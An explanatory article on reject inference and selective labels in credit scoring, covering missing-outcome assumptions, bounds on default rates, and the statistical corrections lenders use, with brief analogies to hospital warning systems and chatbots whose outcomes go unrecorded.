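# Reject inference and selective labels: what credit scoring shows about checking AI systems whose outcomes go unseen

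## How a decision can hide the outcome needed to check it

Reject inference is any method that estimates how rejected loan applicants would have repaid, in order to build or test a credit model. Lenders need such methods because they learn whether a borrower kept up the payments, usually within about two years, only if they approved the loan. They can therefore only partly check the model behind their rejections. The same can happen with any system, including an AI system, whose decisions determine which outcomes people see.

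The problem has two names because two groups of researchers met it separately. Reject inference belongs to credit scoring and dates from the late 1970s, when scoring was drawing attention from lawyers as well as lenders. Hsia's *Credit Scoring and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1978) explained how scoring systems worked and compared them with loan officers' more subjective judgment. Machine learning researchers came to the problem much later, through *selective labels*, data in which the true outcome is recorded only for cases that received a certain decision. That name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), whose main example is bail, since a court learns whether a defendant will return only if a judge releases them. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, treats the two problems as analogous.

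### Scorecards and cut-offs

A scorecard is a model that turns an applicant's details into an estimated chance of default. To build one, an analyst first sorts old loans into good and bad accounts. Lenders define "bad" differently. The usual markers for mainstream borrowers include payments 90 days or more overdue and debts the bank has written off, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, pages dated March 2007), a chapter for bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator. The analyst then looks for details on the application form that separate good accounts from bad, such as time at the current address, and assigns points to each possible answer.

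Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, goes through the steps on a well-known German data set of 1,000 loans, 300 of which defaulted. One of the details is the loan's purpose. In the part of the data used to fit the model, 79 of the 227 loans for a business or a new car (35%) went bad, as did 10 of the 77 loans for a used car (13%). The analyst converts each group into a "weight of evidence", which is the logarithm of the group's share of all bad loans divided by its share of all good loans. Business and new-car loans have a weight of 0.21 and used-car loans −1.06, so a used car counts in the applicant's favor. A logistic regression adds up such weights for all the details to get the log-odds of default, and rescaling converts the log-odds to points. In Szepannek's version, a score *s* corresponds to odds of default of (1/19) × 2^(−(*s* − 600)/50).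 An applicant who scores 600 has odds of 1 to 19, a 5% chance of default, and every 50 points more halves the odds.

The lender then chooses a cut-off score, lends to applicants who score at or above it, and declines the rest. According to the FDIC, managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of the extra bad loans. In Szepannek's data, 148 of the 293 loans held back to check the model scored 492 or more, and 11 of those (7.4%) went bad. Of the 145 that scored lower, 76 (52%) went bad. Szepannek can calculate both rates because the data set contains an outcome for every loan. A lender that had applied a cut-off of 492 would have repayment records for only the 148 loans it made, and just the application forms for the other 145.

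### A lender with 1,000 applicants

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications and accepts 600. Of those 600 borrowers, 30 later default, so the bad rate (the share of borrowers who default) is 5%. The lender rejects the other 400 applicants, and nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. The lender therefore cannot state the bad rate for all applicants, even though it uses the scorecard on all of them.

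Real lenders are often missing a larger share of outcomes. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyzes the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. Of the accepted applicants, 169 (4.2%) defaulted. The outcomes of the other 5,780 applicants are unknown. The paper also examines Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender that publishes its declined applications alongside its funded loans. In 2014 Lending Club funded 223,102 of 1,839,397 applications, so roughly seven in eight have no outcome.

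A lender could lend to some of the people it would normally decline and see whether they repay. The FDIC says this is too expensive and potentially harmful if the only goal is to improve models, and that this is why lenders make inferences about rejected applicants instead.

Let *X* stand for the details on record about an applicant, *A* for the decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and *Y* for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The lender knows *X* and *A* for all 1,000 applicants, but *Y* only where *A* = 1. For a rejected applicant, *Y* is what would have happened if the lender had made the loan.

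### Three kinds of missing outcome

How much the missing outcomes matter depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, and lending has an example of each. To illustrate them, suppose that *X* records only whether an applicant owns a home or rents, and that there are 500 owners and 500 renters. The lender accepts 400 owners, of whom 12 default (3%), and 200 renters, of whom 18 default (9%). Together they make up the 600 borrowers and 30 defaults in the example. The lender rejects the other 100 owners and 300 renters.

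Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the decision is unrelated to both the applicant's details and the outcome: P(*A* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*A* = 1). For example, a lender with money for only 600 loans might choose the recipients by lottery. The rejected applicants would then differ from the accepted ones only by chance, and the best estimate would be that 5% of them, or 20 people, would have defaulted.

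Outcomes are *missing at random* when, given the recorded details, the decision does not depend on the outcome: P(*A* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*A* = 1 | *X*). The name is misleading, since the lender may be choosing deliberately. Suppose it draws lots separately among owners and renters, with better odds for owners. Rejected owners would then default at the same rate as accepted owners, and likewise for renters. Applying the accepted borrowers' rates gives an estimate of 3 defaults among the 100 rejected owners and 27 among the 300 rejected renters, 30 in all. A computer that applies a fixed cut-off to the application form also leaves outcomes missing at random, but the lender then has no accepted borrowers below the cut-off from whom to estimate default rates.

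Outcomes are *missing not at random* when the decision also depends on something unrecorded that is related to the outcome, so *A* still varies with *Y* among applicants with the same *X*. For example, a loan officer might telephone applicants, learn that some are about to lose their jobs, and decline them without making a note. Rejected renters would then be worse risks than accepted renters with identical forms. If rejected applicants would have defaulted at twice the rate of accepted applicants with the same details, 60 of the 400 would have done so.

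| Assumption about the missing outcomes | Defaults among the 400 rejected | Bad rate of all 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | 20 (5%) | 5% |
| Missing at random, given owner or renter | 30 (7.5%) | 6% |
| Missing not at random, with double the risk | 60 (15%) | 9% |

All of these estimates start from the same 600 repayment records. The lender can discard the top row because it can see that it accepted owners twice as often as renters. It cannot choose between the other two rows this way, because they differ only in outcomes it never saw. Assuming triple the risk would fit the records just as well as assuming double. Szepannek regards missing not at random as the most relevant case in practice, and concludes that any inference in that case rests entirely on expert judgment and that the lender can no longer test whether the resulting model is appropriate.

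There is good reason to expect that case in lending, because staff overrule scorecards. *Credit Scoring Models*, a 1997 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, listed the usual grounds: a special bank policy, information the model lacks (such as the applicant's large deposits at the bank), or "gut feeling". An applicant who gets a loan despite a low score, because a banker knows about those deposits, is probably a better risk than the score suggests. The repayment records of such borrowers are therefore a poor guide to how the low scorers the bank turned away would have repaid.

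*Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) repeats a warning from earlier work that anyone correcting for rejections needs the customer details used in the current scorecard. If the bank has since deleted one that is related to repayment, outcomes that were missing at random when the bank made its decisions are missing not at random for a later analyst.

The German bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default, and Bücker says this makes their outcomes missing not at random "by construction". That reason seems insufficient by itself. If the bank had judged applicants only by the 13 recorded characteristics on its scorecard, the outcomes would have been missing at random, however strict the bank was. Better evidence comes from an earlier published estimate that Bücker reproduces, in which acceptance is still associated with repayment after accounting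 for those characteristics. The estimate is very imprecise (a coefficient of 6.8, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 12.7), and Bücker doubts that the data can settle the question.

### Hidden, changed and unrecorded outcomes

When a lender rejects a loan application, it doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. It does find out for the applicants it accepts, so outcomes are missing only for those it rejects.

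Other decisions change the outcome. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening condition, and the staff treat the patient, who stays well. The hospital's record looks complete, but it shows only the outcome with treatment, so the warning may look like a false alarm. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that some sepsis warning systems have led to more treatment, and they argue that evaluators should treat predictions as interventions for reasons like this. In the notation above, *Y* becomes two outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and the hospital sees at most one of them for any patient.

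For some systems, no outcome is recorded even when the system acts. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to appeal a parking fine, reads the answer and closes the window. The chatbot's operator normally has the question and the answer, but no record of whether the advice was right or what the person did with it. A lender at least knows which of its 600 borrowers repaid, while the operator has no such information for most of the chatbot's answers. Refusing to answer also hides an outcome in the same way as rejecting a loan application, because no one sees what would have happened otherwise.

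Confusing these situations leads to the wrong remedy. A lender that approves a few applicants it would normally reject will see whether they repay. A hospital that acts on more warnings does not learn how those patients would have done without treatment. The chatbot could answer every question it receives, and its operator would still have no outcomes unless someone collected them.

### Outcomes analysis and the US guidance

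Banks check their models through a formal process called validation. In the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), it consists of a review of the model's design, monitoring while the model is in use, and *outcomes analysis*, which compares the model's outputs with what then happened. A common form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with results from a period not used to build the model. For scorecards, the FDIC suggests a simple version in which its examiners check whether the delinquency rate rises from one score band to the next as scores get worse.

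For the lender with 1,000 applicants, this check covers only the people it accepted. A scorecard can err by accepting someone who defaults or by rejecting someone who would have repaid, and the lender's records don't show the second error. Suppose 200 of the 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted. The scorecard has then worked well, because the people it rejected were ten times as risky as those it accepted. Now suppose only 20 would have defaulted. That is 5%, the same rate as among the accepted, so the lender has turned away 380 good customers without lowering its default rate. In both cases, its records show 600 loans and 30 defaults. According to *How Costly is Noise?*, a common response is to drop the rejected applicants and measure the score's performance only on approved ones, which doesn't show how many of the rejected would have repaid.

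US regulators have published little guidance on the gap. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance keeps outcomes analysis but excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them novel and quickly changing. It is non-binding, so supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The OCC added that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI.

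None of the 1997, 2011 and 2026 texts addresses the problem that banks can't see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The 1997 bulletin comes closest, by asking banks to track how loans approved below the cut-off perform. In 2011 the regulators addressed missing data only in general terms. They said that where a lack of data limits back-testing, banks should pay more attention to the model's limitations and inform senior management of them. On missing data, the 2026 text says only that a bank's approach to outcomes analysis depends on "data availability", among other things.

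The regulators knew about the problem. The program of the OCC's *Credit Rating and Scoring Models* conference included a session called "Understanding Reject Inference", and the OCC (2006) listed reject inference in workshop slides among the issues in choosing a sample. The FDIC chapter on credit cards also mentions the practice and describes a typical development sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants.

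## What accepted cases can and cannot reveal about rejected ones

The lender with 1,000 applicants knows part of its overall bad rate exactly. It either accepted or rejected each applicant, so the overall rate is a weighted sum:

P(*Y* = 1) = P(*A* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1) + P(*A* = 0) × P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0)

In the example, the default rate across all applicants would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × *r*, where *r* is the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted. The accepted applicants contribute 3 percentage points, but the lender has no data on *r*.

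### Bounds on the overall bad rate

The overall bad rate is 3% if none of the rejected applicants would have defaulted and 43% if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that the rate lies between these *bounds*, the lowest and highest values consistent with its data. They are 40 points apart because the lender rejected 40% of its applicants. More applications would not narrow the bounds if the percentages stayed the same. The German bank in Bücker's study, which rejected 59% of applicants, gets bounds of 1.7% and 60.8%.

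Most lenders would be willing to assume something about the applicants they rejected. Suppose this one is confident that they would have defaulted at least as often as accepted applicants, but no more than five times as often. Then *r* is between 5% and 25%, and the overall bad rate is between 5% and 13%. These ranges are narrower only because of the assumption, and either limit could be wrong. Even the lower limit may be too high. As Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, some applicants have no repayment record because the lender approved them but they took a better offer elsewhere. They may well be better risks than the borrowers the lender kept.

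### Hand and Henley's argument

The lender still has 400 application forms from the people it rejected, but Hand and Henley (1993) concluded in *Can reject inference ever work?* that these forms cannot help unless the analyst adds further assumptions. The proof is in Henley's doctoral thesis, *Statistical aspects of credit scoring* (1995), which Hand supervised.

When outcomes are missing at random, accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded details default at the same rate. A model that correctly describes how default depends on those details among accepted applicants is therefore correct for all applicants. Henley expects outcomes to be missing at random when the new scorecard includes every characteristic the lender used in its earlier decisions.

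Rejected applicants' forms add nothing when an analyst fits a logistic regression. The analyst finds the parameters that make the observed records most probable by maximizing a sum with one term per applicant. If the model gives an applicant a probability *p* of default, the term is log *p* for an accepted applicant who defaulted and log(1 − *p*) for one who repaid. A rejected applicant might have done either, so the term is log(*p* + (1 − *p*)) = log 1 = 0. Because this term is zero whatever the parameters are, adding 400 rejected applicants' forms, or 400,000, doesn't change the fitted model.

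Filling in the missing outcomes with the model's own predictions and fitting again doesn't help either. In the example with owners and renters, adding the 3 and 27 predicted defaults to the real ones gives 15 among 500 owners and 45 among 500 renters, the same 3% and 9% as before. The lender now appears to have 1,000 outcomes, although it has observed only 600. Henley proves that the estimates stay the same in linear regression, and Ehrhardt and colleagues show the same for logistic regression.

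When outcomes are missing not at random, a model fitted to accepted applicants can be badly wrong about rejected ones. Henley had data from a mail order company that included the outcomes of applicants its scorecard would have turned down. The data also included the time since each applicant's last county court judgment, a British court order to pay a debt. The counts below come from that sample, which contained more bad accounts than good ones, so the rates of bad accounts are all high.

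| Last county court judgment | Bad among accepted | Bad among rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Within the past 26 weeks | 103 of 186 (55%) | 722 of 881 (82%) |
| None | 2,114 of 6,857 (31%) | 2,268 of 3,020 (75%) |

An analyst who had only this characteristic and the accepted applicants' outcomes would put the risk of a rejected applicant with no judgment at 31%, when the true figure was 75%. The scorecard had rejected the worse risks using other characteristics, which were missing from the analyst's data. Adding more accepted applicants of the same kind would make the 31% estimate more precise but would not correct it.

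Any improvement on the accepted-only model must therefore come from an assumption or from new information, such as the repayment records of some rejected applicants. A useful test of a proposed correction is to ask which of the two it relies on.

### When the model has the wrong form

The proof assumes that the analyst's formula can describe the true relationship between the applicants' details and default. Ehrhardt and colleagues examined cases where this assumption holds and where it doesn't. They simulated 20 samples of 10,000 applicants, hid the outcomes of everyone below a cut-off, and raised the cut-off step by step. They then tested each model on another 100,000 simulated applicants with known outcomes.

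When logistic regression had the right form, fitting it to accepted applicants alone worked at least as well as every logistic method that also used rejected ones. But at high cut-offs, a Gaussian mixture model did better. It assumes that the details of good applicants follow one bell-shaped distribution and those of bad applicants another, so rejected applicants' details help locate the two distributions. This result is consistent with Hand and Henley's conclusion, because the gain came from an assumption that was true in the simulation.

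A similar model did less well on real loans from Crédit Agricole's consumer finance arm. It was slightly worse than logistic regression when the researchers hid few outcomes, though it showed promise when they hid many. They attributed its weaker results partly to the extra assumptions.

The researchers also simulated applicants for whom logistic regression was the wrong formula. Logistic regression then did worse than the mixture even when no outcomes were hidden. Among the logistic methods, the one fitted only to accepted applicants still did best. So a wrong formula removes the guarantee that the accepted-only model is sound, but it doesn't by itself make the forms rejected applicants filled in useful.

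The type of model matters too. Hand and Henley's reassuring result applies to models such as logistic regression, which estimate the chance of default directly from the applicant's details. An older technique, discriminant analysis, first estimates what good and bad applicants look like, then uses those estimates to calculate the chance of default. Henley warns that a cut-off removes much of the bad group, so discriminant analysis gives a distorted estimate of that group when it uses only accepted applicants. Ehrhardt and colleagues say decision trees can also be biased, even when outcomes are missing at random.

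### Overlap

A wrong formula does the most harm where the lender has no outcomes to correct it with. *Overlap* means that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, or P(*A* = 1 | *X*) > 0 for every *X*. The lender that accepted 80% of owners and 40% of renters had overlap. A lender with a strict cut-off lacks overlap because it accepts nobody below the cut-off.

On the scoring scale described earlier, 600 points means odds of default of 1 to 19, and the odds double with every 50 points fewer. Suppose a lender accepts only applicants with 600 or more, and its model fits them perfectly. Extending the same rule down to 500 points gives odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of default. But below 600, the odds might triple with every 50 points fewer, for example because those applicants have no savings to fall back on. The chance of default at 500 points would then be 32%. Both rules fit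 the lender's borrowers equally well, so its prediction at 500 points depends on which rule it chose.

Gaps like this can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) covers 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans and 337,277 were rejected. Lending Club required a credit score of at least 660 that year. 180,903 applications had a lower score and 23,097 had no recorded score, and none of these became loans. So 52% of the applications had no comparable borrowers. Even if outcomes were missing at random, bounds on the overall default rate would be at least 52 percentage points apart unless the analyst also assumed something about the shape of the model.

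In lending, practices that make outcomes missing at random tend to reduce overlap, and vice versa. A fixed cut-off on a recorded score makes outcomes missing at random, but it leaves no accepted applicants below the cut-off to compare with the rejected ones. Loan officers who make exceptions restore some overlap, but they may rely on information that nobody recorded, in which case outcomes may no longer be missing at random.

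### A loan officer's override

Suppose 100 applicants have almost the same score, just below the cut-off. A loan officer overrules the scorecard and approves 10 of them, and 1 of the 10 defaults. The lender now has some evidence about applicants below the cut-off and wants to know how many of the other 90 would have defaulted.

If the officer picked 10 names at random to meet a sales target, the outcomes are missing at random, and the best estimate is that 9 of the other 90 would have defaulted. But perhaps the officer chose these 10 for their large deposits, which don't appear in the scoring data, and 27 of the other 90 would have defaulted. In both cases, the lender's records show 10 approvals, 1 default and 90 unknown outcomes.

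As with the owners and renters, no statistical test can distinguish between these explanations. Ehrhardt and colleagues cite a general result that for every model in which outcomes are missing not at random, another model in which they are missing at random fits the observed data equally well.

The lender may be able to settle the question by finding out how it made its decisions. If the officer relied on deposits, the analyst can add deposits to the data. But all 10 approved applicants had large deposits, and if none of the other 90 did, the two groups don't overlap on deposits. The lender would then know why the 10 were different, but would still have no evidence about people without large deposits.

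### Training a model and measuring its accuracy

Measuring how well a scorecard works is a separate problem from building one, and in some respects a harder one. A logistic regression fitted only to accepted applicants can correctly estimate how applicants' details relate to default. But its accuracy on all applicants is an average that includes rejected applicants, whose outcomes are missing.

Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, could compare the two because their data came from a lender that had given credit to nearly everyone who applied during a period in 1997. The lender had also recorded which applicants it would normally have accepted, about two-thirds of them. Those decisions followed an existing model without exceptions, and almost all of that model's variables were available, so if the lender had rejected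 the other third, their outcomes would have been close to missing at random.

The researchers trained one model on the applicants who would have been accepted and another on all applicants. They measured how well each ranked applicants outside its training data, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen bad applicant as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. On a test sample of all applicants, the accepted-only model scored 0.7818, only slightly below the 0.7837 for the model trained on everyone.

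A lender without the extra outcomes would have had to test the accepted-only model on accepted applicants, where it scored 0.7932. The error was larger for the share of applicants classified correctly, which was 76.2% among accepted applicants but only 70.8% among all applicants. The usual check would therefore have overstated accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. The cut-off explains a little of this gap. When Crook and Banasik reset the cut-off to suit all applicants, the model classified 71.7% of them correctly.

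If outcomes are missing at random and there is overlap, the lender can correct the measurement by giving more weight to accepted applicants of the kinds it seldom accepts. It accepted 400 of 500 owners, so each accepted owner stands for 1.25 owners, and 200 of 500 renters, so each accepted renter stands for 2.5 renters. The 12 owners and 18 renters who defaulted then represent 15 + 45 = 60 defaults among 1,000 applicants, or 6%. With a strict cut-off, the lender accepts nobody below it and so has no outcomes there to weight. The model might still be good if its formula is right, but the lender's own outcomes could not confirm that.

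### Bounds for comparing models

Two papers from late 2026 give ranges where a lender would usually report a single figure. Mansouri studies a model's worst errors by averaging the loss over, for example, the worst 5% of cases. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted chance of default and the outcome (1 for default, 0 otherwise), so predicting 10% for someone who defaults gives a loss of 0.81.

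Mansouri limits what the missing outcomes could be with a number, Γ (gamma). Among applicants with the same recorded details, the odds of default for rejected applicants must lie between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds for accepted ones. Setting Γ to 1 means assuming that outcomes are missing at random. If accepted applicants default at rate *p*, the rate for rejected applicants can range from *p*/(*p* + Γ(1 − *p*)) to Γ*p*/(1 − *p* + Γ*p*). With Γ = 2, rejected owners in the running example could default at 1.5% to 5.8% and rejected renters at 4.7% to 16.5%, which puts the overall bad rate between 4.6% and 8.5%.

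Mansouri proves that the resulting range for the worst-case loss is as narrow as the data and the chosen Γ allow. If the top of the range is below a lender's limit, the model meets the limit whatever the hidden outcomes are, provided Γ is large enough. If the ranges for two models don't overlap, the model with the lower range is better. The certificates also include a margin for sampling error. More data shrinks this margin but not the underlying range. In simulations, increasing the number of cases from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the average width of the certificates from 0.614 to 0.147, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

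The guarantee requires overlap, sufficiently accurate estimates of who gets accepted and who defaults, and a value of Γ from outside the data. The requirement for Γ is hard to meet. Henley's counts imply that, when court judgments are the only characteristic recorded, the odds of a bad outcome were between 2.4 and 6.8 times as high for rejected applicants as for accepted ones, depending on how recent the judgment was. Recording more characteristics should lower this ratio, but a lender that sees no rejected applicants' outcomes cannot check by how much.

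Mansouri applied the method to three models on the 2012 Lending Club applications. The table gives the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| Model | Accepted only | All applicants, Γ = 1 | All applicants, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with defaults counted double | 0.661 | 0.813 | 0.782–0.833 |
| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.703–0.759 |
| Logistic regression | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.770–0.831 |

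The model that looks best on accepted applicants looks worst on all applicants, even if outcomes are missing at random. Gradient boosting looks better on all applicants than on accepted ones, so testing on accepted cases does not always overstate a model's performance. Its lead over ordinary logistic regression holds until Γ reaches about 2.2.

These figures are not guarantees, because more than half of the applications had no comparable loans. Mansouri had to extend a model of issued loans to those applicants, and acknowledges that the full set of applications does not meet the overlap condition. Lending Club also recorded some details differently for the two groups. For example, the amount on file for a rejected application is what the person asked for, but for a loan it may be lower because staff reduced it. Also, by this measure, a useless model that gives everyone a 50% chance of default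 always has a loss of 0.25, which beats all three models in the table.

A better test used only the 53,367 issued loans. Mansouri hid about 55% of their outcomes in a way that corresponded to Γ = 3, and repeated this 20 times. With Γ set correctly, the method compared 60 pairs of models on their worst 5% of cases. It ranked 37 pairs, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. When Mansouri instead assumed that outcomes were missing at random, the method ranked all 120 pairs across two definitions of "worst cases" and got 16 wrong. This is good evidence that the ranges work when Γ is right, though it doesn't help a lender choose Γ.

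Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask whether a better algorithm exists than the one in use. They have in mind US employment discrimination law, under which a practice that harms a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. In their main result without assumptions about the hidden outcomes, they measure accuracy by the share of correct yes-or-no decisions in each of two groups, and fairness by how close the groups' rates of favorable decisions are. The fairness measure doesn't depend on any missing outcome.

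Their method assumes that the existing algorithm was right in every case where the outcome is missing. Suppose the existing algorithm and a challenger disagree about 100 people in one group, and outcomes are known for 60 of them. The challenger was right about 55 and the existing algorithm about 5. Even if the existing algorithm was right about all 40 others, the challenger wins by 55 to 45. If a challenger wins like this in both groups and is at least as fair, it is better whatever the hidden outcomes are. The paper shows how to find the challenger with the largest guaranteed gain in accuracy. If no challenger passes, the existing algorithm might be as good as any, but the method doesn't prove that it is.

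This approach needs no Γ and allows decisions to depend on unrecorded information. It requires some known good outcomes and some known bad ones for every combination of recorded details. A lender with a strict cut-off cannot meet this requirement for applicants below the cut-off. The October 2026 draft does not apply the approach to real data, and work on how to allow for sampling error in this test is still under way.

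## The statistical corrections banks tried

Bounds give a lender a range, but the lender has to build one scorecard and plan for one bad rate. Analysts have therefore devised many ways to compensate for the missing outcomes. Szepannek lists five that the R package scoringTools implements, and considers their practical benefit still questionable.

Ehrhardt and colleagues wrote the common methods as statistical models to find out what each one assumes. A full model of a lender's data describes how default depends on an applicant's details, P(*Y* | *X*), and how acceptance depends on the details and the outcome, P(*A* = 1 | *X*, *Y*). Most of the methods don't include an explicit model of acceptance, yet each gives the right answer only for certain kinds of acceptance decision.

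To see how far the methods can disagree, suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants fits a new scorecard to its 600 loans, using many details besides home ownership. The scorecard predicts a 10% chance of default for 250 of the rejected applicants and 20% for the other 150.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

The crudest correction is to count every rejected applicant as a default and refit the model. This assumes the lender's past rejections were all correct. In the example with owners and renters, 112 of the 500 owners (22%) and 318 of the 500 renters (64%) would count as defaults, although only 3% of accepted owners and 9% of accepted renters defaulted. A model fitted to these figures mostly predicts whom the lender used to reject. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, mention the method as an option for lenders with great confidence in their earlier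 decisions, but don't recommend it.

*Extrapolation* uses the model's predictions instead. The 250 applicants at 10% contribute 25 expected defaults, and the 150 at 20% contribute 30. Adding the 30 defaults among actual borrowers gives 85 in 1,000, or 8.5%. The figure is right if outcomes are missing at random and the model's formula also holds for rejected applicants.

An analyst can also use these predictions to refit the scorecard. In *fuzzy augmentation*, each rejected applicant enters the data twice, once as a default and once as a repayment. An applicant with a 20% predicted risk of default counts as 0.2 of a default and 0.8 of a repayment. As the previous section explained, refitting a logistic regression to its own predictions returns the same model, so this method neither improves nor worsens the scorecard.

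Crédit Agricole's consumer finance arm had an in-house method called Twins, which gave the same result. The analyst fits one logistic regression that predicts repayment among borrowers and another that predicts acceptance among all applicants, then uses both scores as inputs to a third regression on the borrowers. Each score is a weighted sum of the same applicant details, so the third regression can only produce another weighted sum of them. Ehrhardt and colleagues showed that it always produces the original scorecard.

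Ribeiro and Raimundo use the name fuzzy augmentation for a different method. Its weights come from a model of acceptance, so it treats the chance of rejection as if it were the chance of default. An applicant with a 70% chance of rejection, for example, counts as 0.7 of a default. In their tests on Home Credit, a data set of consumer loans, this method ranked applicants worse than any of the others.

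Some analysts prefer definite labels to fractions. With a *hard cut-off* at 15%, the lender labels the 150 riskier applicants as defaults and the other 250 as good, which gives a total of 180 defaults, or 18%. The method treats a 20% risk as a certain default and a 10% risk as no risk at all. With a cut-off of 50%, the lender would label all 400 as good and report a bad rate of 3%. Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that defaults are so rare that "good" is the more likely label for most rejected applicants, and sometimes for all of them.

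*Reclassification* adds these labels to the data and refits the scorecard. In the iterative version, the analyst relabels the rejected applicants with each new scorecard until the labels stop changing. Ehrhardt and colleagues tested it on 10,000 simulated applicants with a single characteristic, rejecting those with less than a 30% predicted chance of repayment. The model fitted to accepted applicants was very close to the one fitted to everyone. The reclassified model's predictions were too close to 0 and 1, and the theory shows that this bias remains at any sample size.

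*Parcelling* is for lenders who believe that rejected applicants are worse risks than accepted ones with the same score. The analyst divides applicants into score bands and multiplies the default rate among accepted applicants in each band by a "prudence factor" to get a rate for the rejected ones. Some versions then label rejected applicants good or bad at random at that rate, and others count each one as partly good and partly bad. With a factor of 2, the lender expects 50 defaults among the 250 rejected applicants and 60 among the 150, which puts the overall bad rate at 14%. Crédit Agricole commonly used a factor of 1.15 in every band, which would give 9.3%.

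| Treatment of the 400 rejected applicants | Defaults among them | Bad rate of all 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off at 50% | 0 | 3% |
| Extrapolation | 55 | 8.5% |
| Parcelling, risk raised by 15% | 63 | 9.3% |
| Parcelling, risk doubled | 110 | 14% |
| Hard cut-off at 15% | 150 | 18% |
| All rejected applicants bad | 400 | 43% |

The lender's records fit every row equally well, but the rows lead to different decisions. Suppose the lender makes money on loans with less than a 15% risk of default. If it extrapolates, it should start lending to the 250 applicants whose estimated risk is 10%. If it doubles that estimate to 20%, it should keep rejecting them.

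Parcelling addresses the case where outcomes are missing not at random, but its prudence factor comes from the analyst's opinion of how good the loan officers' private judgment is, and the data cannot confirm that opinion. *Bound and collapse*, a more formal method, starts from the lowest and highest possible values and uses a model of why outcomes are missing to choose a point between them, so the result still depends on that model. *Bound and Collapse Bayesian Reject Inference for Credit Scoring* reports that the method classified real data better than traditional methods did when outcomes were missing not at random.

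### Reweighting accepted applicants

*Augmentation*, which credit scorers usually trace to Hsia, leaves the missing outcomes blank and refits the scorecard with the kind of weights the previous section used to measure accuracy. Analysts usually fit a scorecard to accepted applicants, sort all applicants into about ten score bands, and weight each borrower by one divided by the share accepted in their band. In *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, Banasik and Crook (2007) instead fit a separate model of acceptance and weight each borrower by one divided by their predicted chance of acceptance.

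Reweighting assumes that outcomes are missing at random and that there is overlap. Even then, it improves a logistic regression only if the regression's formula is wrong. Banasik and Crook illustrate this with a single characteristic plotted against the chance of repayment. If the true relationship is a straight line, an unweighted regression on the borrowers already estimates its slope correctly, and weighting some borrowers more heavily makes the estimate less precise. If the relationship bends among riskier applicants, extra weight on the riskiest borrowers tilts the fitted line toward the true slope in that range. The lender then gets a noisier estimate but a better fit for marginal applicants, whom it most needs to rank correctly.

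Overlap often fails because some groups never get loans. Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2019), in *Réintégration des refusés en Credit Scoring*, give students and unemployed people as examples. Overlap also fails when a lender follows its scorecard exactly. A perfect model of the lender's decisions would give every borrower a 100% chance of acceptance, so each would get a weight of 1 and the scorecard would not change.

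Even when a few members of a group do get loans, their weights can be very large. The German bank that Bücker studied accepted 63.4% of applications from existing customers but only 6.5% from new ones. One borrower had an estimated acceptance probability of 0.33% and would have counted as about 307 applicants. Because the weights are so uneven, the bank's 4,000 loans carry about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Dropping new customers raises this to roughly 1,950, but it also removes the 3,872 applicants the bank knows least about and most needs a correction for.

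### Mixture models

Analysts usually fit mixture models, such as the Gaussian one in the previous section, by *expectation-maximization* (EM), which alternates between two steps. Suppose the model describes good and bad applicants only by their incomes. The computer first uses its current description of each group to estimate each rejected applicant's chance of being bad. Someone with a 30% chance counts as 0.3 of a bad applicant and 0.7 of a good one. The computer then recalculates the average and spread of incomes in each group, including these fractions, and repeats both steps until the figures barely change.

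Fuzzy augmentation also uses fractions, and Ehrhardt and colleagues show that for a logistic regression it amounts to a single round of EM. A mixture model can reach a different estimate, which helps if incomes follow the distributions it assumes. But if the income distribution has two peaks because some applicants are students and others are in mid-career, the model may partly fit that division instead of the one between good and bad borrowers.

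Mixture models usually assume that outcomes are missing at random. Ehrhardt and colleagues still consider these models the most promising, partly because a lender can compare them without lending to anyone it would normally reject. The lender can use a measure such as the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits the observed data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. This could show that two bell curves describe the application forms badly, but it can't show whether outcomes are missing at random.

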